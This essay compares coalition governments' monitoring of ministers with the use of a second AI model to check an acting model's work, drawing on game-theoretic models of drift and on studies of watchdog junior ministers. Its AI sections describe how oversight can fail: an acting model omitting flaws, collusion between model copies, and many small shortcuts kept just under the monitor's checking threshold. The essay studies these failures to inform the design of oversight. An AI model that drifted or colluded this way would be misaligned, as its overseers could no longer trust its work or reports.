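# Mutual monitoring among AI systems: what coalition cabinets can and cannot teach

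## What do coalition partners and AI systems that check each other have in common?

In mutual monitoring, participants that depend on one another's work also check it. Political scientists have studied this closely in coalition governments, where two or more parties share power but not all their aims. People who use one AI model to check another's work face a related problem, and they can compare their arrangements with those studied in coalitions.

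In a parliamentary democracy, the government stays in office only while parliament tolerates it. Its ministers form the cabinet, and each holds a portfolio, which is a policy area such as finance or health and the department that runs it. When no party has a majority of the seats, several parties often govern as a coalition and divide the portfolios among themselves. *Making and Breaking Governments*, a 1996 book by the political scientists Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle, even defines a government by that division, as "a cabinet seen as an allocation of ministerial portfolios".

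*Ministerial Autonomy, Parliamentary Scrutiny and Government Reform Output in Parliamentary Democracies* (Bäck, Müller and colleagues, 2021) recounts the German coalition talks after the 2017 election, when Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats let the Social Democrats have the finance ministry. Critics accused Merkel of painful concessions. She replied that her party had approved the agreed policies too, and that the finance minister "cannot simply do as he likes". The research has been trying to settle roughly that question, whether a minister can do as he likes.

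### Why the minister knows more

Martin and Vanberg (2005) explain in *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review* that cabinets have to delegate because they are too small and too busy to draft bills collectively. The minister in charge of the policy area usually settles the content and wording of a bill, with help from civil servants.

Economists and political scientists describe such relationships in terms of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and may have its own aims. Here the cabinet as a whole is the principal and the minister is the agent. Unusually, every party in a coalition plays both roles, because it helps instruct the other parties' ministers and its own ministers also take instructions. Voters are the ultimate principal, to whom all the parties answer.

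The cabinet's instruction is the coalition compromise, the policy the governing parties have agreed on. A minister drifts by moving away from it, towards what the minister's own party would choose alone. Martin and Vanberg point out that a minister may drift without any hope of success, because ministers earn credit for unveiling a bill that pleases their own voters even if the coalition partners later rewrite it.

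Drift is hard to stop because a minister's department knows more about its policy area than the partner parties do. It has specialist staff, contacts with interest groups and an up-to-date picture of what is feasible, and the partners mostly have none of these for areas they do not run. According to Bäck and colleagues, this advantage lets the minister control which proposals reach the cabinet and what form they take, and keep a matter off the agenda altogether, which political scientists call gatekeeping. A minister who wants to depart from the compromise can present a slanted bill as the best one possible, or can shelve the issue by pleading complexity or more urgent business if the aim is for nothing to happen. Shelving is harder for the partners to check because there is no bill for them to read.

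*Coalitions and Cabinet Government* (Laver and Shepsle, 1990) presents a theory in which parties deciding whether to govern together must predict what the government will do, and use the allocation of portfolios to judge which promises to believe. If a party is given the health ministry, its partners can easily believe that it will follow its own program there, but they have little reason to believe a promise to pursue policies it openly dislikes. They should therefore expect each minister to pursue the policy of the minister's own party. Bäck and colleagues liken ministers in this theory to "policy dictators" within their jurisdictions.

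That picture assumes that almost all policy-making happens inside the executive and that only departments have the resources and technical competence to produce workable proposals. Laver (1998) states this assumption in *Models of Government Formation*, a review of the field. Most European cabinets are formally bound by collective responsibility, but on this view that rule matters less than who has the staff. Laver also concedes that simple models of this kind sharpen intuition but fit real governments somewhat less well.

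Other work treats full autonomy as one end of a range. In Martin and Vanberg's model, ministers have full autonomy only when their partners would lose too much by challenging them. Dragu and Laver (2019) asked in *Coalition Governance with Incomplete Information* how a cabinet should make decisions when its members do not know one another's true preferences. They found that the best compromise comes from what they call constrained ministerial government, in which each minister has wide power within limits.

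### What each party gains by breaking the bargain

If ministers do rule their own areas, both parties could do better under a different arrangement, even though this one might seem fair because each gets exactly what it wants somewhere. A small example in the style of Bäck and colleagues' diagrams shows this.

Suppose economic policy is on one axis and social policy on the other, each running from 0 to 10. Party A wants (0,0) and holds the economics ministry. Party B wants (10,10) and holds the social affairs ministry. A party's unhappiness with a policy is the straight-line distance between that policy and the point the party wants, so A's unhappiness with a policy at (x, y) is √(x² + y²).

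If each party rules its own area, the result is (0,10). A gets the economic policy it wants but a social policy far from what it wants, and each party is at distance 10 from its ideal point. If they meet halfway in both areas, the result is (5,5), which is √50, or about 7.1, from each ideal point, so both prefer it. Economists would call (0,10) Pareto inferior, because another outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

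The halfway deal requires A's economics minister to propose 5 when A wants 0. Suppose the minister proposes 0 instead and tells the cabinet that new circumstances have made 5 impossible. B lacks the staff to show otherwise, and keeps its own promise on social policy. The result is (0,5), at distance 5 from A and √125, or about 11.2, from B. The four possible outcomes look like this:

| | B keeps the compromise | B breaks it |
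|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the compromise** | (5,5): A at 7.1, B at 7.1 | (5,10): A at 11.2, B at 5 |
| **A breaks it** | (0,5): A at 5, B at 11.2 | (0,10): A at 10, B at 10 |

Smaller numbers are better. A does better by breaking the compromise whether B keeps it (5 against 7.1) or breaks it (10 against 11.2). B is in the same position, so both break it and end up at 10, although each would have had 7.1 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

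Monitoring is meant to solve this problem. Bäck and colleagues list several tools: written coalition agreements, cabinet committees, "watchdog" junior ministers (deputies who belong to a different coalition party from their minister) and, above all, parliamentary committees. Each gives B some independent way to test the claim that 5 is impossible.

Detection alone may not be enough to deter a breach, though. Suppose B keeps its side of the deal, catches A's breach with probability p, and can then restore (5,5). If A breaks the deal, its expected distance is 7.1p + 5(1 − p). This is less than the 7.1 it gets by keeping the deal unless detection is certain, so A loses nothing by trying. Suppose now that getting caught also carries a penalty, such as a public humiliation that A minds as much as k extra units of distance. A then does better by keeping the deal if pk is greater than 2.1(1 − p).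 The penalty must exceed 2.1 if B catches half of all breaches, but only about 0.5 if B catches four in five.

The table also shows why B would check on A without being paid to. A's breach moves B from 7.1 to 11.2, a loss of 4.1.

How general the dilemma is depends partly on how policy distance is measured. The example uses straight-line distance, which treats one gap of 10 as worse than two gaps of 5, and its whole case for compromise rests on that. Laver notes that nearly everyone in the field measures distance this way, but that one research group simply added up the gaps on each dimension. By that measure, the split outcome and the halfway deal are both at a distance of 10 for each party, so there is no joint gain for monitoring to protect. Laver found it striking how little debate there had been over which measure is right.

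Whether monitoring is worthwhile also depends on what the parties care about, as Falcó-Gimeno (2014) argues in *The Use of Control Mechanisms in Coalition Governments*. Suppose A puts nine-tenths of its weight on the economy and one-tenth on social policy, and B does the reverse. If we multiply each squared gap by its weight before adding them and taking the square root, each party is about 3.2 from the split outcome and 5 from the halfway deal. Even the best even-handed bargain, at (1,9), only reduces the distance to 3. Such partners can be content to leave each other alone. Falcó-Gimeno adds that parties which expect to govern together again may keep their word without any controls, because a reputation for cheating would hurt them later. Monitoring is worthwhile when partners care about each other's areas and cannot count on governing together again.

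### One model acts, another checks

Suppose a company has an AI model, the acting model, rewrite its payroll software. The model produces ten thousand lines of code overnight, and nobody on the staff has time to read them. So the company has a second model, the monitoring model, review the code and report any problems. The staff then decide whether to install the new software, based largely on that report.

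The acting model is in a position much like a ministry's. It has read the files, and its summary may be the only record of which options it tried and which it dropped. If it found a flaw and left it out of the summary, the monitoring model may have no reason to look for it. This is the counterpart of gatekeeping by a ministry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of information gap with the sale of a used car. The seller knows the car's condition, but the buyer cannot rely on the seller's word, even when the seller is honest. One costly remedy is to hire an outside inspector. The monitoring model fills the inspector's role, and it helps only to the extent that it is independent of the acting model.

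A monitoring model can be more or less independent of the acting model, the one it monitors. A developer is the company or laboratory that builds a model. A training run is the process, often months long, that sets a model's internal numbers by exposing it to data. Each run produces one model, which the developer can copy as often as it likes. A model family is a series of models from one developer, often with overlapping data and methods. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older models from OpenAI, belong to one family, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, belongs to another. The monitoring model can be a copy of the acting model, come from a different training run at the same developer, or come from another developer. It is an open question whether even using a different developer's model ensures that the two models have different aims.

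The roles line up as follows.

| Role | In a coalition | In AI oversight | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work and knows most about it | Minister | Acting model | Fairly close |
| Checks the work | Partner party | Monitoring model | Doubtful: drift costs the party something, and may cost the model nothing |
| Relies on the check | Voters | People who read the report | Doubtful: voters can punish a party that kept quiet, and people may have no similar hold over a model |
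| Sets the standard | The parties, by negotiation | People, by instruction | Doubtful: the partner party helped to write the deal it enforces |

Another difference is that coalition partners can monitor each other, because each party has its own ministers. AI oversight might work that way, with models taking turns acting and checking, but using a monitoring model doesn't require this.

### Collusion

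Mutual monitoring fails if the watcher and the watched work together. Collusion here means cooperation between them, or among several agents, at the expense of those they answer to. Hammond and colleagues note that no universal definition exists, though most definitions also include secrecy. If two parties openly agree to leave each other's ministries alone, that is collusion only if someone outside the agreement loses by it.

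Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate to arrange it, and tacit when they do not. Two party leaders who agree over dinner not to challenge each other's bills are colluding explicitly. If each notices that the other does not object as long as they do not object either, and both carry on this way without discussing it, the collusion is tacit.

Software can collude tacitly. German filling stations began adopting price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020), whose results Hammond and colleagues report, found that adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two sellers. The pattern strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together, though it is hard to say in what sense such simple programs intended anything.

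The distinction between explicit and tacit coordination may not hold for more advanced models. One reason, according to Hammond and colleagues, is that AI systems may communicate in forms very different from human ones. They add that two systems can also coordinate because of something in their shared past, without exchanging messages at the time. Copies of one model are the extreme case. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a near-copy of itself may cooperate because it reasons that the copy will make the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality. Hammond and colleagues discuss it as a way for AI systems to avoid conflict, but it could also lead a model to stay silent about problems it finds in a copy it is monitoring.

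Coalition parties must overcome their rivalry for votes before they can collude, but two models with the same unwanted aim have no such obstacle. Hammond and colleagues count cooperation between such models as collusion too.

A monitoring model may also fail to report a flaw because it has made the same mistake as the acting model. This is a correlated error, not collusion, but people reading the report see no sign of a flaw in either case. Better training in spotting flaws might fix the error, but it would not stop a monitoring model from leaving out a flaw it had found.

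## When is it worth a partner's while to check a minister?

In the example with two ministries, A's breach left B 4.1 units worse off, and that loss was B's reason to check. But checking takes staff time and goodwill, so B may let a small breach pass. Martin and Vanberg used a game, meaning a set of possible moves with a payoff for each player, to work out how large a breach has to be before a partner objects. They then tested one of the game's predictions on 336 bills.

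### The game

The game deals with one issue at a time, such as how generous a benefit should be. Party A holds the ministry and wants the policy to be 0. Party B wants X, so a larger X means a more divided coalition. Their compromise is X/t, where t is at least 1. If t is 2, the compromise is halfway between them, and if t is 1, it is what B wants. Martin and Vanberg do not explain how the parties reached the compromise, and they assume that both agree on where it lies.

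A's minister first proposes a policy, w. If B accepts it, w becomes law. If B challenges it, the compromise becomes law, B loses c, and A loses d. The loss c covers the staff time a challenge takes and whatever else B could have done with that time. The loss d covers A's wasted drafting and the embarrassment of failing to get its bill through.

A and B each care about the final policy and their own costs. Only A also gains from the proposal itself, because its voters like to see their minister ask for what they want. The weight a measures how much the proposal matters to A. If a is 1, A minds making a proposal one unit from its ideal as much as it minds a law one unit from its ideal.

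To solve the game, start with the last move. If B accepts w, it ends up X − w away from what it wants. If it challenges, it ends up X − X/t away and has also paid c. So B accepts when X − w is no greater than X − X/t + c, which simplifies to

w ≥ X/t − c.

Martin and Vanberg call X/t − c the amendment threshold. B tolerates drift of up to c, because B would lose more than it gained by correcting anything smaller.

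A can work this out as well. If the threshold is zero or below, A proposes 0 and gets it. Otherwise A has two options worth considering. It can be cautious and propose exactly X/t − c, the lowest policy that B will accept. Both the proposal and the law are then X/t − c away from A's ideal, so A loses (1 + a)(X/t − c). Or it can be defiant and propose 0, knowing that B will overturn it. A then loses X/t + d, but it has shown its voters exactly where it stands. Defiance is better when

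X/t + d < (1 + a)(X/t − c), which means X > t(d + (1 + a)c)/a.

Above this second limit, the position-taking threshold, the coalition is so divided that A would rather lose publicly than ask for something its voters would find weak.

Suppose the compromise is halfway (t = 2), a challenge lowers B's payoff by 1 and A's by 0.5, and a is 1. The position-taking threshold is then 2 × (0.5 + 2 × 1)/1 = 5.

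| B's ideal point (X) | Compromise | Lowest proposal B accepts | A's loss if cautious | A's loss if defiant | A proposes | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no need | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 3 |

When X is 2, the minister gets everything A wants and B doesn't object. This is the ministerial autonomy of Laver and Shepsle's theory. When X is 4, the minister takes 1 unit of drift and B accepts it. When X is 6, the minister asks for 0 and B restores the compromise at 3.

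The most divided of these coalitions is the only one that ends up with the policy it agreed on, but B is no better off for it. In all three rows, B does 1 unit worse than if A had proposed the compromise. That loss comes from drift in the first two rows and from making the challenge in the third.

### What parliaments did to 336 bills

If the game is roughly right, we should see partners openly correct ministers more often on issues that divide the coalition. Martin and Vanberg (2004) argued in *Policing the Bargain* that parties use parliament to scrutinize bills from "hostile" ministers, meaning those from a partner party. In their 2005 work, they measured how much parliament changed such bills.

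Martin and Vanberg studied bills introduced in Germany between 1983 and 1994 and in the Netherlands between 1982 and 1994. All six governments were majority coalitions, and both parliaments had specialist committees that roughly matched the ministries. Martin and Vanberg compared each bill as the minister introduced it with the version that left the lower house, and counted the articles (the numbered clauses of a bill) that members had altered, deleted or added. The average bill had about eight articles, and members made about four changes to it. Roughly 30 percent of the bills left the lower house unchanged.

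To measure division, they used an expert survey that placed each party on a 20-point scale in eight policy areas. For each bill, they calculated how far the partner party was from the minister's party in the relevant area, giving more weight to larger partners and to issues the coalition cared about. Removing those weights made almost no difference to the results.

Bills had about 30 percent more article changes when division within the coalition was one standard deviation higher. Martin and Vanberg also simulated a bill of average length at two levels of division, one standard deviation below the mean and one above. The median number of changes was twice as high at the higher level. More than 20 percent of bills would pass unchanged at the lower level, compared with about 8 percent at the higher level. The link also held in each country separately.

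Division between the minister and the opposition had no detectable effect, even though it was on average almost four times as large as division inside the coalition. This counts against the simpler explanation that members of parliament just rewrite whatever they dislike. Opposition members disliked these bills the most, but they didn't have the votes to change them. Behrens, Nyhuis and Gschwend (2023), in *Constructive and Destructive Legislative Review*, found an extreme case in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Between 2006 and 2018, opposition parties there proposed amendments to more than 28 percent of government bills, and parliament adopted none of them.

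Parliament made about 27 percent fewer changes to bills from ministries with a watchdog junior minister. Martin and Vanberg think the junior minister catches drift while the ministry is still drafting, which leaves less for parliament to fix. That's reasonable, but the estimate is much less certain than the one for coalition division. It only just reaches significance at the usual 5 percent level, and only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient. Parliament would also make fewer changes if the junior minister only reassured the partner party.

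### What a count of changed articles cannot show

Counting changed articles gives the same weight to a change that halves a tax as to one that only corrects a reference. It also cannot show whether a change brought the bill closer to the compromise. Martin and Vanberg knew this, but they counted articles because judging the substance would have required expertise in every policy area.

A change to a bill also doesn't have to be a correction. In the game only A has voters to impress, but in a real coalition B has them too. In *Legislative Review and Party Differentiation in Coalition Governments*, Fortunato (2018) examined more than 2,200 government bills in three parliamentary democracies and found that partners amended each other's bills more vigorously when voters saw the parties as similar. Fortunato's explanation is that such parties need to show voters they are different. Any count of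 changes therefore probably includes some made for this reason to bills that had not drifted.

The type of change also matters. Striking out a paragraph takes little work, but writing a better one takes time and knowledge of the subject. Behrens and colleagues found that opposition parties favour striking out much more than coalition parties do. They argue that an informal rule discourages coalition parties from deleting parts of a partner's bill, because doing so could threaten the government, so these parties rewrite the offending passage or attach conditions to it. If this is right, partners mostly have to make the corrections that take more work, which makes c larger and lets ministers drift further.

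Other ways of measuring change don't always produce the same result. *Legislating or rubber-stamping?* compared the wording of Swiss bills before and after parliament considered them. It found that members changed a bill more if it was subject to direct democracy or attracted media attention, but it did not confirm an influence of coalition politics. Martin and Vanberg's result may therefore depend partly on the country or the measure.

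The biggest gap, which follows from the game itself, is that the data can't distinguish bills that matched the compromise from bills that departed from it and went uncorrected. In the first two rows of the table, the law is 1 unit away from the compromise and parliament has changed nothing. Parliament would also have changed nothing if the minister had proposed the compromise. The 30 percent of bills that parliament left unchanged could include both kinds.

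### A minister with no audience

Ministers reveal some of their drift because they want their voters to see it. Reducing a weakens that motive. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the position-taking threshold rises from 5 when a is 1 to 8 when a is 0.5 and 32 when a is 0.1, and it grows without limit as a approaches 0. When a is 0, A never has a reason to provoke a challenge, however divided the coalition is.

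So the open challenges disappear, but the drift remains. A proposes the lowest policy that B will accept, or one slightly higher to be safe, and drift settles at or just below the cost of checking, c. If c is 1, coalitions at X = 6 and X = 60 both drift by about 1, and neither argues in public.

Real ministers probably handle both kinds of issue. In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Martin and Vanberg argue that most supporters judge a coalition deal by its most visible features, so parties try to satisfy them on those features and make trade-offs on outcomes that are harder to observe. In the game, a might be large for the headline rate of a tax and close to zero for the depreciation rules in an annex, which would make quiet drift more likely in the annex.

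An acting model has no voters, so its a is close to zero unless its training rewarded bold proposals even when a checker rejected them. Suppose the model that rewrote the payroll software overnight tends to skip work in ways that still make the job look finished. If it can estimate how much effort the monitoring model will put into any one problem, the game predicts many small shortcuts, each slightly too minor to be worth pursuing, and almost no reports of trouble. A perfectly faithful model would also produce almost no reports, so the staff can't tell the two cases apart by counting them. They would have to examine a sample of the code much more thoroughly than the routine check does.

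This prediction applies only to a model that has an aim of its own and can judge where the limit is. A model that merely makes mistakes will make both large and small ones, and a decent monitoring model will report the large ones.

Harsher penalties don't change how much drift B tolerates, because d, the cost to A of losing a challenge, does not appear in the amendment threshold. They can even make matters worse. In the example with X = 6, when d is 0.5, the position-taking threshold is 5 and the minister proposes a defiant bill, which B corrects to 3. Raising d to 2 moves the threshold to 8. The minister then proposes 2, a drift of 1, and the bill passes unchallenged.

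Penalties start to matter when A isn't sure how much drift B will tolerate. Suppose X is 4, the compromise is 2, a is 0, and B is equally likely to lose 0.5 or 1.5 by challenging. A can play safe and propose 1.5, which B always accepts, for a loss of 1.5. Or it can gamble and propose 0.5. Half the time B accepts and A loses 0.5; otherwise B restores the compromise and A loses 2 plus the penalty d. The gamble's average loss is 1.25 + d/2, so A gambles if d is below 0.5 and plays safe if it is above. This gives designers a reason to keep an acting model uncertain about how thoroughly anyone will check a given piece of work.

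### What the game takes for granted

B sees the full proposal before deciding whether to challenge it. Martin and Vanberg acknowledge that they emphasize position-taking rather than what the minister knows and the partner doesn't. Their game also starts with a proposal, so it can't represent gatekeeping.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game between two AI models. The first does a task and may cut corners, and the second decides whether to inspect the result. The second model incurs a penalty each time it inspects, whether or not it finds a problem. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behavior more likely.

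Suppose the monitoring model earns 10 points for catching a fault and loses 1 point per inspection, with no penalty for false alarms. If the acting model misbehaves 5 percent of the time, an inspection earns 0.5 points on average and loses 1, so the monitoring model learns to stop inspecting, and misbehavior grows. If the acting model misbehaves 20 percent of the time, an inspection earns more than it loses, and misbehavior falls. The two effects balance at 10 percent, or at 30 percent if the penalty per inspection is 3 points. In general, with a reward r for a catch, a penalty i per inspection and a penalty f per false alarm, the balancing rate of misbehavior is (i + f)/(r + f).

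As in Martin and Vanberg's game, the cost of checking determines how much misbehavior remains, though here the amount is a frequency instead of a distance. A stiffer penalty for the acting model again doesn't reduce misbehavior; it only lowers the equilibrium rate of inspection. Agarwal and colleagues add that this equilibrium is generally unstable, and that models which learn by small adjustments may never settle there. The formula is therefore better for predicting whether a change in costs will raise or lower misbehavior than for forecasting how often a model will misbehave.

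Martin and Vanberg also assume that drift hurts B and that a challenge always works. Coalition parties come reasonably close to meeting both conditions, but a monitoring model may lose nothing from drift, and it can only write a report, which the staff may not act on. Let h be the share of the drift that B feels, and q the chance that a challenge succeeds. A challenge is then worth hq times the drift, so B tolerates drift of up to c/(hq). In the original game h and q are both 1. If each falls to one half, B tolerates four times as much drift, and if either falls to zero, B has no reason to challenge. The opposition parties in Baden-Württemberg had plenty of reason to object, but their challenges had no chance of succeeding (q = 0). They kept proposing amendments anyway, presumably for the benefit of their voters, but a monitoring model has no voters to give it that motive.

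### What sets the cost of checking

Parliamentary rules can make checking easier. German committees could rewrite a bill behind closed doors before it reached the full chamber, while Dutch committees could only offer amendments for the chamber to vote on. German bills underwent about 59 percent more changes, which fits the idea that correcting a bill is easier in private, although Martin and Vanberg warn against reading much into a comparison of two countries. In *Coalition Government, Legislative Institutions, and Public Policy in Parliamentary Democracies*, Martin and Vanberg (2020) studied social protection policy in 15 countries and found that the strength of legislative institutions significantly affected how much influence each coalition party had.

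Checking can also become more burdensome under the same rules because there is more to check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling developers' output with AI. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90 percent of the proposed code changes. The company had 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. An hour spent on one change now left more of the others unread. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 percent.

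He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so the thinner review did not cause a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse only the changes whose faults they notice, and by definition nobody pursues drift that is too small to be worth checking for.

A company can respond by spending more on checks. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm that divides its budget between AI capacity and verification, such as hidden tests that stop an AI agent from getting credit for code that only appears to work. In the model, each extra unit of verification cuts the agent's incentive to chase the score by the same proportion. One unit leaves 37 percent of the incentive and two leave 14 percent, so the second unit removes less than the first. More verification always reduces the waste, but that does not mean firms buy too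 little of it. Shifting a little money from capacity to verification still helps, because the agents divert less effort and the firm gets about as much useful work from a slightly smaller system.

The company that He and colleagues studied turned mostly to automated review, and the share of changes reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. An AI check costs very little, and in both games a small c should leave little room for drift. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects that if the acting and monitoring models make correlated errors, the apparent amount of verified work can hold steady or grow while more faults get through. On this view, c is small only for faults that the monitoring model can detect.

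## Do watchdogs placed inside a ministry really watch?

Checking a ministry should take less effort if a coalition partner has someone inside it. A watchdog junior minister, a deputy from a different coalition party than the minister, can usually see plans long before they become bills. But researchers disagree about whether parties appoint these deputies to watch, and for a long time hardly anyone studied what the deputies did in office.

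*Keeping Tabs on Partners* (Thies 2001) makes the case for calling junior ministers watchdogs. Coalition parties can let each minister rule a policy area, as Laver and Shepsle expected, or they can delegate the work and monitor the result. To monitor a minister from Party B, Party A can appoint one of its own members as that minister's deputy. *Manifestos, Salience And Junior Ministerial Appointments* (Greene and Jensen 2014) compares this to a fire alarm, because party leaders don't have to patrol the ministry if someone there will alert them to trouble. By this logic, the best watchdog is one who disagrees with the minister and so has the strongest reason to report a breach.

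Thies expected parties to rely less on watchdogs where other institutions could restrain a minister. Wikisum's *Thies*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, reports that ministers in Italy, the Netherlands and Japan nearly always had a deputy from a rival party or faction. Ministers in Germany, where parliament has stronger powers of review, had one much less often, as Thies expected. A single party governed Japan for much of the period, and during that time the deputies came from rival factions within it.

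### Watchdogs or spare jobs?

A party may place a deputy in a rival's ministry for reasons other than watching the minister. Manow and Zorn (2004), in *Office versus Policy Motives in Portfolio Allocation*, point to Italy's Christian Democrats, who had on average 15 ministers and 29 junior ministers (undersecretaries). If the party put one junior minister in each of its own ministries, it had 14 left to place elsewhere. Thies allowed for a party running out of junior ministers to send, but not for it having too many.

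A surplus can explain why small parties' ministers nearly always had a junior minister from another party, but it does less to explain why large parties' ministers did too. Suppose a government has 20 ministries with two junior ministers each. The large party has 15 ministers and 30 junior ministers, the small party has 5 and 10, and a lottery decides which junior minister goes where. About 94 percent of the small party's ministers would then have at least one junior minister from the large party, even though nobody had tried to watch anyone. Only about 44 percent of the large party's ministers would have at least one from the small party.

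Manow and Zorn have another explanation for why parties placed deputies in one another's ministries. Under a long-standing informal arrangement, an Italian undersecretary could hand out the ministry's favors in his own constituency. Each party would then want a deputy in the ministries with the most to give away, including those run by other parties. Manow and Zorn suspect that much the same happened among the Japanese factions. They list Thies's data as 68 governments in Germany, Italy and Japan, without the Netherlands. Their doubts therefore cover Italy and Japan, the two countries on that list where watchdogs were common.

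Since the same pattern can come from watching or from sharing out jobs, Manow and Zorn looked for evidence that would tell the two motives apart. They started from a well-known regularity, which is that a party with 60 percent of a coalition's seats in parliament usually gets about 60 percent of its ministers. They then asked what happened when a party got fewer ministers than that. Here are two ways of dividing 20 ministers and 30 junior ministers, from the point of view of a party with 60 percent of the seats:

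| What the parties mainly want | Ministers | Junior ministers | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Influence over policy | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |

In the top row, the party accepts less than its full share of ministers and receives extra junior ministers in compensation. Manow and Zorn argue that a party that cared mainly about policy would refuse this trade. Ministers can propose laws, but the junior ministers in their data could not, so the party would be giving up some of its power to propose laws for a chance to monitor other ministers. A party that wants influence should fight for its full share of ministers and then place junior ministers wherever it needs to watch, even if the overall division of posts ends up less proportional.

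Manow and Zorn applied this test to 215 coalitions in 11 countries between 1949 and 2004. They also checked whether governments created more posts when more parties joined, which they took as another sign that parties wanted jobs. Parties in Italy, Belgium, France and, to some extent, Portugal seemed mainly interested in jobs. Those in Sweden, Luxembourg and, less clearly, Norway seemed mainly interested in policy, while those in Germany, the Netherlands and Austria were mixed. The ranking correlated moderately (0.55) with an earlier survey that asked experts on each country what its parties valued.

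The test is indirect, though. It treats all ministries as equally valuable, and it gives each country an average that may hide large differences between its ministries. A party can also accept a junior post as compensation and still ask the person in it to report back. Manow and Zorn do establish that a count of rival deputies can't show that anyone is monitoring.

### Where parties send them

According to Greene and Jensen, Christine Lipsmeyer and Heather Pierce found in *The Eyes That Bind* (2011) that ideological disagreement between coalition partners largely drives the appointment of watchdogs. *The Spy Who Loved Me?* (Askim, Karlsen and Kolltveit, 2018) quotes Lipsmeyer and Pierce's conclusion that parties use such posts when differences are "substantial" and the "stakes are high". If the posts were only spare jobs, parties would have no special reason to place them under the ministers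 they disagree with most.

Greene and Jensen studied 125 coalitions in ten countries, recording whether each party had a junior minister in each ministry. To find out which issues mattered to a party's activists, they compared its election programs over time. When a party shortens its list of topics, the ones it gives more space to are probably those its most committed members care about. Parties were more likely to place a junior minister in a ministry that dealt with such an issue if they also disagreed with the minister's party.

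Falcó-Gimeno tested the earlier claim that monitoring is worthwhile when partners care about the same issues and can't count on governing together again. In Western Europe, parties were more likely to appoint watchdog junior ministers under each of these conditions. But partners were more likely to write a detailed coalition agreement if they often governed together. Perhaps parties write down the promises they already expect to keep, and appoint watchdogs where they are less sure.

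Parties use watchdogs selectively. By one count that Askim and colleagues cite, about 80 percent of coalition governments in ten European countries since the 1940s have had watchdogs, but a government that has them may have them in only a few places. The Norwegian coalition of 2001 to 2005 had them only in the finance ministry and the prime minister's office. Its successor had them in six places, and the government that took office in 2013 had them in nine of 16 ministries.

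These choices are hard to explain if parties were only handing out jobs. They suggest that party leaders, at least in some countries, wanted someone to keep watch, but they don't show whether the people appointed did so. Falcó-Gimeno acknowledges that the argument assumes watchdogs work, or that parties believe they do. There was reason to doubt that they work, because Daniela Giannetti and Michael Laver, whose results Greene and Jensen mention, had found that junior ministers in the Italian government formed after the 1996 election had limited influence over policy.

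### What the deputies say they do

In 2015, Askim and colleagues sent a survey to all 283 people who had worked as state secretaries (Norway's junior ministers) or political advisers in the 2001–2005 and 2005–2013 coalitions, and 206 replied. Twenty of those had been state secretaries under a minister from another party, and 19 of them described their tasks on a five-point scale.

Sixteen of the 19 state secretaries followed issues in the ministry for their own party "to a large extent". Fourteen of them also told the minister, to the same extent, what their own party thought. Two, or about one in ten, monitored without giving much advice, and three did little of either. None chose the top of the scale for either task. Most spent much of their time on ordinary work, and 12 said they relieved and advised the minister to a large extent, as any other state secretary would.

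Other people in government saw the posts similarly. Askim and colleagues asked all the respondents why parties appoint deputies from outside the minister's party. On a 1-to-5 scale of importance, following issues in the ministry scored 4.5 and warning the minister of objections scored 3.9. Sharing out posts fairly among the parties scored 3.0, so the explanation Manow and Zorn favored for Italy had some support in Norway too, though much less.

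Askim and colleagues expected deputies to monitor more in the second coalition, which had a majority and could settle more matters before they reached parliament. They found little difference. In both coalitions, more than 90 percent of respondents called monitoring an important reason for the deputies' posts.

This is good evidence that the deputies saw monitoring as part of their job, but much weaker evidence that they caught anything. The survey asked whether they followed issues for their party, and a deputy who read the ministry's papers and called the party leader once a week could truthfully say yes without ever finding a slanted bill. Askim and colleagues also relied solely on the deputies' own accounts, from a country where coalition partners trust each other more than usual.

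### Serving two masters

A watchdog junior minister is an agent with two principals: the minister and a party leader who may want something different. Each principal may try to win the junior minister over or keep the other's influence out, and the junior minister may be tempted to play one off against the other.

The minister has some advantages over the deputy. The two meet almost every day, and the minister decides which meetings the deputy attends and which policy areas the deputy runs. Arco Timmermans observed in 2003 that some Dutch watchdogs had started out checking the minister but turned into "guide dogs" while in office, carrying messages between the ministry and their own party to help things go smoothly. Wolfgang Müller and Thomas Meyer use the word "lapdogs" for deputies who come to identify with the minister they are supposed to watch.

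Askim and colleagues do not think a deputy who advises the minister has failed as a watchdog. They found that 14 of the 16 deputies who monitored also gave advice, and they describe these deputies as liaison officers who serve both principals. A deputy who warns the minister early that a plan will be unacceptable can prevent a breach that the party would otherwise have to repair. Nineteen of 20 deputies said that bringing in their party's views had helped to clear up disagreements early, and one wrote that such advice avoided problems when it came at the right time.

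This offers another explanation for Martin and Vanberg's finding that parliament made about 27 percent fewer changes to bills from ministries with a watchdog. If the deputy tells the minister what the partner party will accept and the minister adjusts the bill, parliament has less to change, even if the deputy never reports a breach.

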